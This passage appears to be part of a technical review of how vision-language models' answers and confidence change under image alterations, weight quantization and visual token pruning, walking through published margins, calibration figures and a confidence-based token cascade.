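| Gemma-3-12B | 53.0% | 31.6% | 67.1% |

The researchers conclude that robustness doesn't improve with size. The clearest evidence comes from Gemma. The 12B model is more accurate than the 4B model, but rotation changed 25.9% of its answers, compared with 17.3% for the 4B model, and shifts changed 14.5%, compared with 9.7%. Better reading of written instructions can't explain those differences. The LLaVA comparison is weaker because 33% accuracy is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and a model that always chose the same option regardless of the picture would be perfectly stable. The researchers don't rely on the 32B result, whose low accuracy they attribute to the scoring method.

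Their explanation is that larger models have "sharper yet more fragile decision boundaries". Comparing margins across model sizes could test this. If it is right, larger models should have larger margins on the original images, and those margins should shrink more after a small alteration. The paper does not include this comparison.

More recent models also change their answers. Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, slightly brightened or darkened the images in a set of physics questions and tried up to 15 versions of each. At least one version changed the answer on 9.6% of the questions for GPT-5.5, 21.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, 47.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 62.4% for Gemma-3-12B. The more accurate models were more stable, the opposite of what Wani and colleagues found within model families. The models also wrote out their reasoning, so one changed word early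 on could lead to a different conclusion. Some of the changed answers from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 may be due to chance, because closed models don't always give the same reply to the same request.

### How far the hidden state moved

A hidden state is the decoder's vector for a token at a given layer. The model converts the last layer's hidden state into logits. Wani and colleagues compared the last-layer states for the original and altered images using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. They call a drop in this similarity "representation drift" or "embedding drift".

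With no options in the prompt, the mean similarity at the last token before the reply was 0.989 for shifts, 0.963 for rotations and 0.866 for written instructions. When the prompt listed the options, the figures were 0.995, 0.976 and 0.918.

These averages include the cases in which the answer changed. If the states behind unchanged answers had not moved at all, the 19.2% of cases that flipped would need an average similarity of about 0.30 to bring the overall average down to 0.866. That is unlikely, so the states behind unchanged answers almost certainly drifted somewhat, but the paper doesn't report how much.

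A similarity of 0.866 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar the states for two unrelated images are. The researchers therefore measured the distance (1 minus the similarity) between the states for random pairs of images, which averaged 0.228. Shifts moved the state by 4.1% of that distance, rotations by 8.8% and written instructions by 77.7%. These percentages are the basis for the claim that an overlay can move the state nearly as far as a different image would.

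The 77.7% comes from a state averaged over the tokens of an answer that the model wrote in its own words, so different wording can change the state. Wani and colleagues acknowledge this and say they base their conclusions about drift on other states, but their main-text comparison with unrelated images uses this one.

The result also depends on the model. In Gemma-3-4B, written instructions moved the same kind of state by only 18% of the distance between unrelated images, slightly less than rotations did. Yet the instructions changed 20.3% of its answers, about the same share as in Qwen3-VL-2B.

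### From drift to the margin

When two answers differ in a single token, the margin depends on the hidden state h in a simple way:

margin = (w_correct − w_rival) · h

Here w_correct and w_rival are the output weight vectors for the two tokens, and the dot is the inner product. If the state moves by Δh, the margin changes by (w_correct − w_rival) · Δh. The state of Qwen3-VL-8B has 4,096 dimensions, but only movement along one direction, w_correct − w_rival, can raise or lower this margin.

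Models usually rescale the state to a standard length just before this step, which complicates matters slightly. Suppose the similarity between the rescaled states is 0.918, the average for written instructions when the options are listed. The new state is then 0.918 times the old one plus 0.40 times a perpendicular vector of the same length, so

new margin = 0.918 × old margin + 0.40 × s

where s is the margin that the perpendicular vector would produce by itself. Starting from a margin of 5, the new margin is 4.6 if s is 0, 0.6 if s is −10, and 8.6 if s is 10. The similarity is the same in all three cases.

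*Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) proves that drift limits how much support can be lost in models that compare an image vector with one vector per class, all of length 1. Moving the image vector by a distance δ can reduce the top class's lead by at most 2δ. A large loss is therefore impossible after a very small movement, but may or may not follow a large one.

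*ALPS* (2026), a study of image encoders before and after further training, found that high average similarity did not by itself prevent worse performance on language tasks when nonlinear processing followed.

Language models use some hidden-state directions that have little direct effect on their output. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found that the output weights of text-only models such as GPT-2 map part of the hidden-state space to nearly zero, and that certain neurons write almost exclusively to that part. These neurons can still affect the output scores indirectly, because they make the hidden state longer and the model then shrinks all of it more when rescaling.

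Jung and colleagues come closest to testing this in VLMs. They measured how far the hidden state at the last token of the prompt moved when an image was changed. It moved 15.2 on average when the answer flipped and 15.6 when it didn't, but the directions differed.

They then tried to restore the original answers by weakening the state's component along eight directions. For Gemma-3-12B on robot scenes, directions estimated from flips scored 73.4 on a combined measure of restoring changed answers and preserving unchanged ones, while directions estimated from harmless changes scored 61.5. On medical images the gap was much smaller, 70.0 against 67.9. These results concern flips, not margins, but if the size of the movement doesn't separate changed answers from unchanged ones, it is unlikely to indicate how much support an unchanged answer has lost.

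### The margins that were published

Wani and colleagues write that a positive but shrinking margin indicates "latent instability even when the output label remains unchanged". They define the margin but publish no average or distribution of it for unchanged answers.

They do plot margins for a few individual images, measured as the original answer's lead over its strongest alternative. Two plots show the effect of adding noise, and two show the effect of removing fine detail or coarse structure. In these plots, the margin falls well before the answer flips. This is weakened support if the original answers were correct, but a handful of examples can't show how common it is. Noise and filtering hide visual information, so these cases lack the main advantage of shifts and rotations. The noise experiment is also puzzling because about half of its answers flipped, compared with 2.9% under Gaussian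 noise in the GQA check. The datasets and noise levels differ, but the gap is very large.

The only average margin in the paper concerns flips on POPE. The researchers first asked POPE's questions with a blank image, and the model answered "no" nearly every time. They treat this as its language prior, the answer it gives without visual evidence. But a blank image contains none of the objects POPE asks about, so the model may also be reading the image correctly. Blank images also don't always produce a "no". In Lan and colleagues' margin table, a plain black image left "yes" and "no" about equally probable.

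Wani and colleagues then looked at questions on which the model had wrongly said "yes" to the original image. The alterations moved its scores towards "no", so support for the correct answer grew. For the answers that flipped, the margin (the score of "yes" minus the score of "no") was about −0.96 on average. If this figure describes the scores after the flip, the model favored "no" by about 2.6 to 1. Written instructions and cropping, however, more often turned a correct "no" into a "yes".

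### Scores measured in a follow-up study

In *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter*, an overlapping team (Bucarelli, Wani and colleagues, 2026) later tested Qwen3-VL-2B and 8B on 500 images from GQA and 500 from CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes. They made 78 altered versions of each image and measured how the log-probability of the correct answer changed.

Altering the image sometimes lowered the log-probability of the correct answer and sometimes raised it. In one example, shifting a photograph of two dogs on a bed by four pixels lowered the 2B model's log-probability for the correct answer on all four plainly worded questions, by 0.03 to 0.76. In the 8B model, it fell on two of the questions, by up to 0.43, and rose on the other two, by up to 0.40. On CLEVR, the alterations on average raised the 8B model's log-probability for the correct answer to plainly worded questions.

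Log-probability is a poor substitute for the margin here because it also depends on how the model tends to start its reply. For "What color is the wall?", the 2B model gave the correct answer, "white", a log-probability of −19.42 on the original photograph, or about 4 in a billion. "White" still ranked first among the four options, but the model would probably have begun its reply with some other word. Wrapping the question in polite instructions to read it carefully raised the log-probability of "white" to −0.16, a probability of 0.85.

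Bucarelli and colleagues report the margin, meaning the correct answer's lead over the best wrong answer, only for unaltered images, where the longer wording widened it by about 5 units. They say they left out how it varied across the altered images because the correct answer and its best rival can both be near the maximum log-probability, which makes the difference noisy. But two competing answers can't both have a probability near 1, and even a noisy margin would show whether the lead tended to shrink.

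They do compare the average size of the change in log-probability, ignoring its direction, with the share of altered images that changed the answer.

| Model and dataset | Below 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 3 | 3 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, GQA | 2.6% | 6.4% | 10.3% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, GQA | 2.4% | 5.4% | 7.7% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, CLEVR | 2.0% | 3.1% | 11.2% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, CLEVR | 1.4% | 3.7% | 4.4% | 7.8% |

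Even where the log-probability moved by an average of 3 to 6 units, 83% to 92% of the answers stayed the same. A few very large movements could account for part of that average, but probably not all of it, so sizable changes in log-probability without a change in answer are likely to be common in these models. The table combines rises with falls and includes answers that were wrong from the start, so it can't show how many correct answers lost support.

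## The model's weights are stored in four bits

Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Flip*, changed the model instead of altering the image with masks, shifts or written instructions. They stored the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) less precisely. With 4-bit weights, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave a different answer to 265 of POPE's 9,000 questions and got three fewer right overall. The scores behind the other 8,735 answers also changed, but it is less clear whether the correct answers lost support.

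### Rounding the weights

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, usually 8 or 4 instead of 16, to save memory. In the simplest method, described by Khan and T (2026) in *One Model, Two Precisions*, the quantizer takes a group of, say, 128 weights, spaces levels evenly from the smallest to the largest, and rounds each weight to the nearest level. Four bits allow 16 levels and eight bits allow 256. If a group runs from −0.30 to 0.45, the 4-bit levels are 0.05 apart and a weight of 0.12 becomes 0.10. With 8 bits it becomes 0.1206. More elaborate methods use sample data to reduce the resulting error. Saha and colleagues don't name the method they used.

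The rounding errors add up as the model processes its input, and they change the final logits. Small models can lose a lot of accuracy. Khan and T found that a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-0.6B, a text model, gave different answers from the 8-bit copy on half of their multiple-choice questions, and its accuracy was 36.8% instead of 49.5%. Larger models usually lose much less.

POPE is relatively insensitive to this kind of damage. *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization in LLMs* (2025) compares several methods of compressing LLaVA-1.5-7B. With one method, going from 4 to 3 bits lowered the score on MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test, from 62.5 to 46.3, while the POPE score rose from 87.2 to 87.5. A 2-bit version made with another method scored zero on seven of the eight other tests but 68.0 on POPE.

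### The Prior Reversion Score

Saha and colleagues compare the effect of compression with the effect of removing the image's content. They run each question three times:

1. The original run uses the photograph and 16-bit weights.
2. The replacement run keeps the 16-bit weights but overwrites all of the image tokens with one average token, computed from other images.
3. The compressed run uses the photograph and 8-bit or 4-bit weights.

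In each run they take the scores of "yes" and "no" and subtract the average of the two from both. If g is the score of "yes" minus the score of "no", this leaves the pair (g/2, −g/2), so only the gap matters. Let d be the change in this pair from the original run to the replacement run, and q the change from the original run to the compressed run. The Prior Reversion Score (PRS) is

PRS = (q · d) / (‖d‖² + ε)

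where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With two answers, the formula becomes much simpler, because both changes lie along the same line:

d = ½ (g_replacement − g_original) × (1, −1)

q = ½ (g_compressed − g_original) × (1, −1)

The inner product q · d is then half the product of the two differences in g, and ‖d‖² is half the square of the first difference. One factor cancels. The gap g is the margin when the correct answer is "yes" and minus the margin when it is "no", but the change of sign affects the top and bottom of the fraction equally. Ignoring ε, we get

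PRS = (compressed margin − original margin) / (replacement margin − original margin)

PRS therefore measures how far compression moves the margin towards its value with average image tokens, as a fraction of the full distance. Suppose the margin is 4 in the original run, 3.5 after compression and −2 with average tokens. The score is (3.5 − 4) / (−2 − 4) = 0.083, or one twelfth. A negative score means compression moved the margin away from its value with average tokens.

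Saha and colleagues use "prior reversion" only for the direction of the movement. They reject the reading the term suggests, that the compressed model falls back on what it would guess without seeing the image.

Because the score is a ratio, a small loss can give a large score when the replacement barely changes the margin. A loss of 0.5 gives a score of 0.083 if the replacement lowers the margin by 6, but 1 if it lowers the margin by only 0.5. The analysis therefore leaves out the 723 of 9,000 questions on which the replacement moves the margin by less than about 0.43 units (a cutoff of 0.302 on the length of d). Including them lowers the mean score at 4 bits from 0.076 to 0.046, so their own mean must be about −0.30.

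### How far the scores moved

On the remaining 8,277 questions, LLaVA's mean PRS was 0.0094 with 8-bit weights and 0.0760 with 4-bit weights. On average, the 4-bit model thus moved 7.6% of the way to the average-token output. The score was positive on 63.7% of the questions at 8 bits and on 72.7% at 4 bits. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mean PRS was also higher at 4 bits, but its values were much smaller, 0.0002 at 8 bits and 0.0140 at 4 bits. The sizes are not directly comparable between the two models because their cutoffs and numbers of image tokens differed.

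Saha and colleagues give no confidence interval for the mean scores and treat the comparison between 8 and 4 bits as descriptive. The order held in all three POPE sets and with looser and stricter cutoffs. This is weaker confirmation than it may seem, because the same 1,500 "yes" questions make up half of each set.

The mean also obscures considerable movement away from the average-token output. Setting negative scores to zero raises the 4-bit mean to 0.127, so those scores lowered it by 0.051. Based on these figures, the margin moved an average of about 17% of the distance on questions where it moved towards that output and 19% where it moved away. The overall mean is positive because the margin moved towards that output on more questions, not because it moved further in that direction.

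The paper doesn't report the distances, so we can't convert these percentages into lost margin. If we assume, only for illustration, that the average tokens changed every margin by 6 units, a mean of 0.076 would correspond to 0.46 units, about a fifth of the fall of 2.36 under Lan and colleagues' black mask.

### "Yes" questions and "no" questions

With average image tokens, LLaVA answers "yes" to only 0.6% of POPE questions, so the replacement margin is nearly always negative when the correct answer is "yes". If the model originally answered such a question correctly, a positive PRS means that answer lost support.

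When the correct answer is "no", the average tokens also lead to the correct answer, and the effect depends on how strong that "no" is. If the margin is 3 in the original run, 5 with average tokens and 3.2 after compression, PRS is 0.1 and the correct answer has gained support. If the margins are 6, 4 and 5.8, PRS is also 0.1, but the correct answer has lost support. On half of the benchmark, we therefore can't tell from a positive score whether support rose or fell.

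Saha and colleagues don't publish PRS separately for the two kinds of question, but we can split the flips using their other figures. Accuracy fell by 0.033 percentage points, which is three questions out of 9,000, so 134 answers became wrong and 131 became right. Combining accuracy with F1 (a measure of how precisely and completely the model detects the objects that are present) gives the number of correct answers to each kind of question. The paper also reports that 66 correct "yes" answers turned into "no". Together, these figures give the following breakdown.

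| Correct answer | Right at 16 bits | Became wrong | Became right | Right at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (4,500 questions) | 3,495 | 66 | 84 | 3,513 |
| No (4,500 questions) | 4,241 | 68 | 47 | 4,220 |
| Total | 7,736 | 134 | 131 | 7,733 |

This assumes that the 66 cases are all the correct "yes" answers that were lost. The paper counts only those where the average tokens also gave "no", but the average tokens nearly always gave "no".

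In total, 152 answers changed from "no" to "yes" and 113 from "yes" to "no". Although compression moved the scores towards an output that is almost always "no", the answers shifted slightly towards "yes". POPE counts each "yes" question three times, so the 66 lost answers come from only 22 questions. If we count each "yes" question once, the totals are 96 and 69.

The gains and losses nearly cancel because wrong answers, which tend to have weaker support, change more often than correct ones, as Dutta and colleagues found in text models. With one 4-bit method, Llama 2 70B changed 13.2% of its wrong answers on MMLU and 5.0% of its correct ones. The difference was larger in LLaVA, which changed 10.4% of its wrong answers and 1.7% of its correct ones. A wrong answer to a yes/no question can only change to the right one, so the higher rate of change among wrong answers made up for there being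 fewer of them.

The published figures also imply a minimum number of unchanged answers with weakened support. At 4 bits, PRS was positive on 6,014 of the 9,000 questions, and the original model had correctly answered "yes" to 3,495. These groups must share at least 6,014 + 3,495 − 9,000 = 509 questions. Removing the 66 flips and the roughly 54 questions on which the average tokens gave "yes" leaves at least about 390 that the 4-bit model still correctly answered "yes", but with less support than before. They make up 11% of its unchanged correct "yes" answers. The true share is probably much higher, but some of the losses may be tiny.

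### Other ways of removing the image

The result depends on what replaces the image. Saha and colleagues tried five replacements and report the 4-bit score for each POPE set.

| Replacement | "Yes" answers in the replacement run | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token from other images | 0.6% | 0.061 | 0.091 | 0.076 |
| Average of the image's own tokens | 2.1% | 0.066 | 0.091 | 0.081 |
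| All zeros | 100% | 0.049 | 0.070 | 0.068 |
| Tokens from another image | 27.8% | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| Plain gray image | 0.0% | 0.004 | −0.042 | −0.039 |

The model always answers "yes" when the replacements are zeros and almost always answers "no" when they are average tokens, yet compression moved the scores towards both outputs. This could happen if both replacements produce fairly weak answers and compression weakens strong answers of either kind. For example, a "yes" whose margin drops from 6 to 5.5 moves closer to both a weak "yes" and a weak "no". In that case, correct "yes" and "no" answers both lost support. But a general lean towards "yes" could also produce part of this pattern by weakening strong "no" answers, and it would fit the flips better. Separate margins for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no" would show which explanation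 is right.

The gray image passes through the vision encoder like any other picture, while the other replacements are inserted after the encoder. With the gray image, the effect disappears in one set and reverses in the other two, so the 4-bit model isn't simply shifting towards the answers it would give without a picture.

Saha and colleagues found further support for this conclusion when they measured how strongly each version of LLaVA responded to having the image replaced by the average tokens. The 4-bit model's median response was 1.058 times the original's, so compression hadn't made the model less sensitive to its image tokens.

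They also checked whether the changed answers matched those of the replacement run. At 4 bits, 42.6% did, compared with 42.7% after they shuffled the data among questions of the same type with the same correct answer. They take this as a sign that the changed answers don't revert to the replacement answer. But the replacement answer is "no" on 99.4% of the questions, so shuffling could hardly change the match rate, and a match shows little more than a change from "yes" to "no".

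### Giving some weights more bits

If the shift comes from particular parts of the model, storing those parts more precisely might undo it. Saha and colleagues divided LLaVA's weights into 57 groups and raised one group at a time from 4 to 8 bits, testing each change on 1,024 separate questions. They judged each change by a loss that combines the positive part of PRS with any increase in the correct answer's negative log-probability. The second component is close to a direct measure of weakened support, but they report only the combined loss.

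Extra bits helped in the first half of the decoder, but in the second half they slightly increased the loss on average. Thirteen of the 32 decoder blocks increased the loss when stored at 8 bits. The ranking of the groups was also unstable, with a correlation of only 0.31 between two halves of the questions.

Next, they chose the best groups for each question after seeing all the results. Such a choice always appears to help, because it also picks groups that did well by chance. They therefore repeated it on shuffled data, first swapping results between questions and then between groups. With 10% more storage, the real gain over a fixed plan was 1.35, and the shuffled gains were 1.66 and 1.23. The real gain needed to exceed both shuffled gains, but it did not do so with 5%, 10% or 15% more storage. Three automatic selectors, which had to choose before the answer was known, all picked the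 same plan for every question.

A lower PRS isn't necessarily better. Visual contrastive decoding, a method for reducing object hallucination, also runs the model on a noisy copy of the picture and subtracts part of the resulting scores from those for the original picture. At full strength, it lowered the 4-bit model's mean PRS on all questions from 0.046 to −0.688. The share of "yes" answers rose from 42.1% to 57.8%, and accuracy fell from 85.9% to 83.2%.

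### Noise, a constant shift or shrinking margins

Compression could change the margins without weakening support on average. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) examines quantized reward models, which score competing responses, and treats the margin after quantization as the original margin plus random noise. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, an answer with an original margin of m flips with probability

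Φ(−|m| / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is 16% for a margin of one σ, 2.3% for two and 0.1% for three. In 30 combinations of model and quantization method, between 88.9% and 100% of the flips occurred at margins below 2σ. The formula worked less well for language models used as judges, some of which flipped at margins of 3σ to 5σ. One was predicted to change 23.6% of its decisions and changed 37.6%.

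If rounding only added noise centered on zero, about as many margins would grow as shrink. LLaVA's scores moved towards the average-token output on 72.7% of the questions, so its margins probably also changed systematically. In the text model studied in *Sirius-Tiamat*, rounding the weights moved the margins by a constant amount plus noise and didn't shrink them in proportion to their size. Whether VLMs behave the same way is unknown.

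The flip rate may give a rough idea of how much the probabilities changed. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) found that, in 802 compressed or otherwise altered language models, the flip rate was about equal to the average total variation, which for two answers is the absolute change in the probability of "yes". If this held for LLaVA on POPE, flips on 2.9% of the questions would imply an average change of roughly 3 percentage points. Margins could still have moved a lot on confident answers, where even a large change in the margin barely affects the probability. The relation also has exceptions, since *Sirius-Tiamat* found it for rounded weights but not for deleted layers.

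### Confidence and calibration after quantization

Earlier work on text models measured support for the correct answer more directly. Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024), in *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?*, compressed four models of about 7 billion parameters to 4 bits and tested them on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the best ending for a passage. The mean probability of the correct ending fell significantly in all four models, from 56.8% to 53.7% in LLaMA and by 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points in BLOOM, OPT and Mistral.

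These averages include questions that the models got wrong or whose answers flipped, so they don't isolate weakened support. Confidence in the chosen ending fell only from 96.8% to 96.5% in LLaMA and stayed within 0.04 points of the original in the others, so a user watching only that confidence would have seen almost no change.

Proskurina and colleagues also found the largest changes where the original model had been least confident. Part of this may be because they measured probabilities, which shift more for the same change in margin when the model is uncertain.

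*Evaluating the Impact of Post-Training Quantization on Reliable VQA with Multimodal LLMs* (Kurz, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on calibration for VLMs that write their answers. It tests Idefics3-8B and Qwen2-VL-7B on VQAv2, a large set of questions about photographs, using one quantization method that needs no sample data (HQQ) and one that does (MBQ). Confidence is the joint probability of all the tokens in the answer. The "usable" columns give the share of questions a model could answer at a 1% error rate if it started with those it was most confident about.

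| Weights | Idefics3 accuracy | Calibration error | Usable | Qwen2-VL accuracy | Calibration error | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 79.3% | 5.1 | 23.6% | 83.0% | 3.5 | 42.6% |
| 4-bit, HQQ | 77.2% | 6.1 | 16.3% | 82.2% | 4.0 | 39.5% |
| 4-bit, MBQ | 78.1% | 5.2 | 18.0% | 82.5% | 3.7 | 41.1% |
| 3-bit, HQQ | 64.0% | 7.9 | 0.1% | 80.1% | 9.1 | 21.2% |
| 3-bit, MBQ | 71.2% | 3.9 | 7.2% | 81.2% | 4.6 | 37.7% |

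With 8-bit weights, accuracy and calibration error were practically unchanged. At 4 bits, Idefics3 lost one or two points of accuracy, but its usable share fell by about a quarter or more because some errors ranked among its most confident answers. Calibration error generally rose, but in the 3-bit MBQ version of Idefics3 it fell from 5.1 to 3.9, even though the model became much less useful and its accuracy dropped by 8 points. Its confidence presumably dropped even further.

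Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025), in *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, found improvements more often, but they tested CLIP and similar VLMs, which classify an image by comparing its vector with the vectors of possible labels and don't generate text. Calibration improved in nearly 40% of 20,160 evaluations with 8-bit weights and activations, and accuracy improved as well in 8.5%.

The result depended on the training data and the quantization method. Models trained on curated data often became better calibrated, while calibration error rose by 49% in those trained on LAION, a large and noisy web collection. Rounding the text encoder without retraining was especially harmful. Bouguerra and colleagues suggest that the curated models improved because quantization reduced their overconfidence, but they also report that these models were underconfident before quantization.

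After quantization, they adjusted a single number that scales all of the scores, which gave their lowest calibration errors. The average error of the fully quantized models fell to 1.1%, compared with 6.9% for the originals. They didn't make the same adjustment to the originals, so this comparison doesn't show that lower precision caused the improvement.

Calibration can change while confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones about as well. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, asked Llama-3-8B the same 3,000 trivia questions at 16 bits and at roughly 5 bits. The AUROC of its confidence, which measures this separation, changed by at most 0.04 in each of four subject areas, and the ranking of the areas stayed the same. This evidence is limited because it covers only one model and four areas. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026) compares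 VLMs at different precisions on degraded images.

Confidence can also change a lot when very few decisions flip. When *Sirius-Tiamat* removed the top 6 of its text model's 28 layers, only 0.7% of the decisions changed and accuracy went from 87.3% to 87.2%, but calibration error rose by 33 points. Rescaling all the scores by a single factor corrected the calibration error. Rounding the weights to 4 bits instead changed 5.5% of the decisions, with no clear change in calibration error.

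## Some of the image tokens are discarded

Token pruning removes some of the image tokens the decoder receives, without changing the model's weights. People use it for speed and usually check only that accuracy holds up. In *When Does Visual Token Pruning Improve Calibration?*, Tan, Feng and colleagues (2026) also checked the model's confidence. Confidence fell even on answers that stayed correct, and in some models this made it more reliable.

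### Why tokens are pruned and how they are chosen

LLaVA-1.5 turns every picture into 576 image tokens, and a short question adds about 60 text tokens, so most of the decoder's work is processing the image. With 64 image tokens, the decoder of LLaVA-1.5-7B processed about five times as many questions per second in large batches. This speedup can disappear when questions arrive one at a time. Choosing 128 tokens by coverage raised the time per question from 52.7 to 72.2 milliseconds, because the selection took time and needed a second run of the vision encoder.

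Lan and colleagues deleted tokens at random, but practical methods try to keep the useful ones. Many rely on attention, the mechanism by which a token assigns weights to other tokens and draws information from them. One rule keeps the patches that receive the most weight from the encoder's class token, which summarizes the whole picture. FastV, a widely used method, keeps all image tokens through the first two decoder layers, then ranks them by the attention they receive from the end of the prompt and removes the lowest-ranked ones from later layers.

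Coverage selection instead looks for a set of tokens that represents the whole picture. It adds tokens one at a time, each time choosing the token v with the largest gain:

gain(v) = sum over all tokens u of max(0, sim(u, v) − C(u))

Here sim is the similarity of two tokens and C(u) is the similarity of u to the closest token already kept. Suppose no tokens have been kept yet, and a wall patch has a similarity of 0.9 to 100 other wall patches, which gives it a gain of 90. Once it is kept, a second wall patch with a similarity of 0.92 to the same 100 gains only 2. A chair patch with a similarity of 0.8 to ten chair patches that resemble nothing already kept gains 8, so it is added before the second wall patch. A method called SCOPE combines the two approaches by multiplying this gain by the token's attention weight.

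Both approaches have known weaknesses. *Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs* (2026) shows that attention rankings can be unstable, describing a token that could drop from first place to 300th after slight noise. It also finds that DivPrune, which keeps tokens as different from each other as possible, can discard important patches and keep uninformative ones. In *How Reliable Is Visual Token Selection?* (2026), changing the padding color or the resolution reshuffled the attention rankings, but mostly in uninformative regions. The players and the ball in a sports photograph kept their high weights.

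### Confidence on POPE

Tan and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and Qwen2.5-VL with 3, 7 and 32 billion. They used POPE, GQA and, for three of the models, the illustrated questions from ScienceQA, a multiple-choice science test. On POPE, confidence is the larger of p(yes) and p(no), divided by their sum. That sum averages more than 0.999, so almost no probability goes to answers that begin any other way.

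These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on all 9,000 POPE questions. CDPruner is another method that favors varied tokens.

| Selection | Accuracy, 128 tokens | Calibration error | Accuracy, 64 tokens | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 87.0% | 0.017 | 85.1% | 0.025 |
| CDPruner | 87.9% | 0.015 | 88.0% | 0.007 |
| Random | 83.6% | 0.046 | 79.5% | 0.071 |
| Class-token attention | 84.5% | 0.050 | 80.5% | 0.090 |
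| FastV | 77.8% | 0.146 | 71.1% | 0.214 |

With all 576 tokens, accuracy was 87.0% and expected calibration error was 0.040. Coverage selection with 128 tokens kept the accuracy and cut the calibration error by more than half.

The original model was overconfident, with an average confidence of 0.906 and an accuracy of 0.870. With 128 tokens chosen by coverage, accuracy was still 0.870, but average confidence was at most 0.887, because calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. If confidence fell further, the model would eventually become underconfident, and calibration would get worse again.

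The fall in average confidence could have come entirely from wrong answers or answers that changed, so Tan and colleagues compared confidence question by question. On answers that stayed correct, it fell by 0.02 to 0.03, so these answers had weakened support. The change was small. Over all answers, right and wrong, the average lead of the chosen answer shrank from 3.2 to 2.9 units with 128 tokens, a drop about an eighth as large as the one Lan and colleagues measured under their black mask.

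Average confidence fell by three to four percentage points on wrong answers and by one to two on correct ones. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes, improved from 0.099 to 0.094, because the drop on wrong answers improved it more than the drop on correct answers worsened it. Among answers given with a confidence of at least 0.9, the share that were wrong fell from 5.7% to 4.1%.

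Tan and colleagues also rescaled each model's scores by a single factor, as in the quantization studies. Calibration error was then 0.013 for the full model and 0.005 for the one pruned by coverage. SCOPE's error was also 0.013, so its advantage over the full model disappeared. Pruning by coverage therefore did more than lower every score in proportion, but rescaling alone removed most of the original error.

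The improvement also depends on the model. Lower confidence reduces an overconfident model's calibration error only if accuracy falls by less. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, coverage selection with 22% of the tokens lowered calibration error from 0.032 to 0.017. The error rose in the three Qwen2.5-VL models, from 0.067 to 0.074, from 0.082 to 0.084 and from 0.085 to 0.109, and accuracy fell by 1.5 to 3.3 points. On GQA, LLaVA-1.5-7B lost 2.9 points of accuracy and its calibration error rose from 0.053 to 0.056.

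### Errors and the evidence that was removed

Using class-token attention to choose which image tokens to keep barely lowered LLaVA's average confidence, to 0.895, although accuracy fell much further. Across the pruning settings, Tan and colleagues measured how well the kept tokens covered the picture. Coverage had a rank correlation of 0.89 with accuracy, −0.03 with average confidence and −0.92 with overconfidence. When the kept tokens covered less of the picture, the model tended to make more mistakes but was no less confident on average.

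A correlation across selection methods can't show that the missing tokens caused the mistakes, so the researchers edited the set of kept tokens directly. They used POPE questions about objects that were in the picture and always kept 64 tokens. Where attention selection or FastV had dropped every token of the object, they restored up to eight of them in place of randomly chosen kept tokens. Where coverage selection had kept some of the object's tokens, they replaced those with tokens from elsewhere in the picture. Each control swapped the same number of tokens without adding or removing any of the object's.

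| Selection | Edit | Questions | Correct before | After the edit | After the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-token attention | object restored | 504 | 12.5% | 61.7% | 13.3% |
| FastV | object restored | 1,260 | 5.0% | 64.6% | 5.2% |
| Coverage | object removed | 3,567 | 83.3% | 33.1% | 83.2% |

Because POPE repeats some "yes" questions, these are probably 168, 420 and 1,189 distinct questions. The effects are still far too large to be chance, and discarding an equal number of other tokens as a control had almost no effect. The object's own tokens therefore matter far more than the others, at least for which answer the model gives. The black-mask experiment had no such control. A third of the answers were still "yes" after all the object's tokens were discarded, perhaps because of the surroundings or because neighboring tokens carried some information about the object.

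Confidence was a poor indicator of these errors. On the FastV questions, average confidence was 0.910 although only 5% of the answers were correct, so the model was answering "no" with high confidence about objects whose tokens had been discarded. Restoring the tokens lowered confidence to 0.825 and raised accuracy by almost 60 percentage points. The correct answer, "yes", had an average probability of at most 0.14 before the tokens were restored, and that probability must have risen substantially for so many answers to change.

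A known programming error doesn't explain FastV's poor results at these budgets, because Tan and colleagues found and corrected it. The error was a shortcut that set the discarded tokens to zero instead of removing them. Zeroed tokens still take a share of the attention, and with hundreds of them, accuracy on POPE fell to 50.1%, about the same as guessing.

### A token budget that depends on confidence

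If confidence falls when pruning has removed something important, a system can use it to decide which questions need the full image. Tan and colleagues built such a system, a two-stage cascade:

1. The model answers the question with 64 image tokens.
2. If its confidence reaches a threshold τ, the system returns that answer.
3. Otherwise the model answers again with all 576 tokens, and the system returns the second answer.

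To set τ, they ran both versions of the model on a set of calibration images and recorded, for each image, the share of questions on which the cascade's answer would differ from the full model's. They then chose the lowest threshold that satisfied

(sum of these shares over the n images + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the disagreement they were willing to accept. The added 1 allows for the worst possible result on the next image. With 250 calibration images and ε at 2%, the average disagreement on those images must be no higher than about 1.6%. This step requires the full model's answers but no correct labels.

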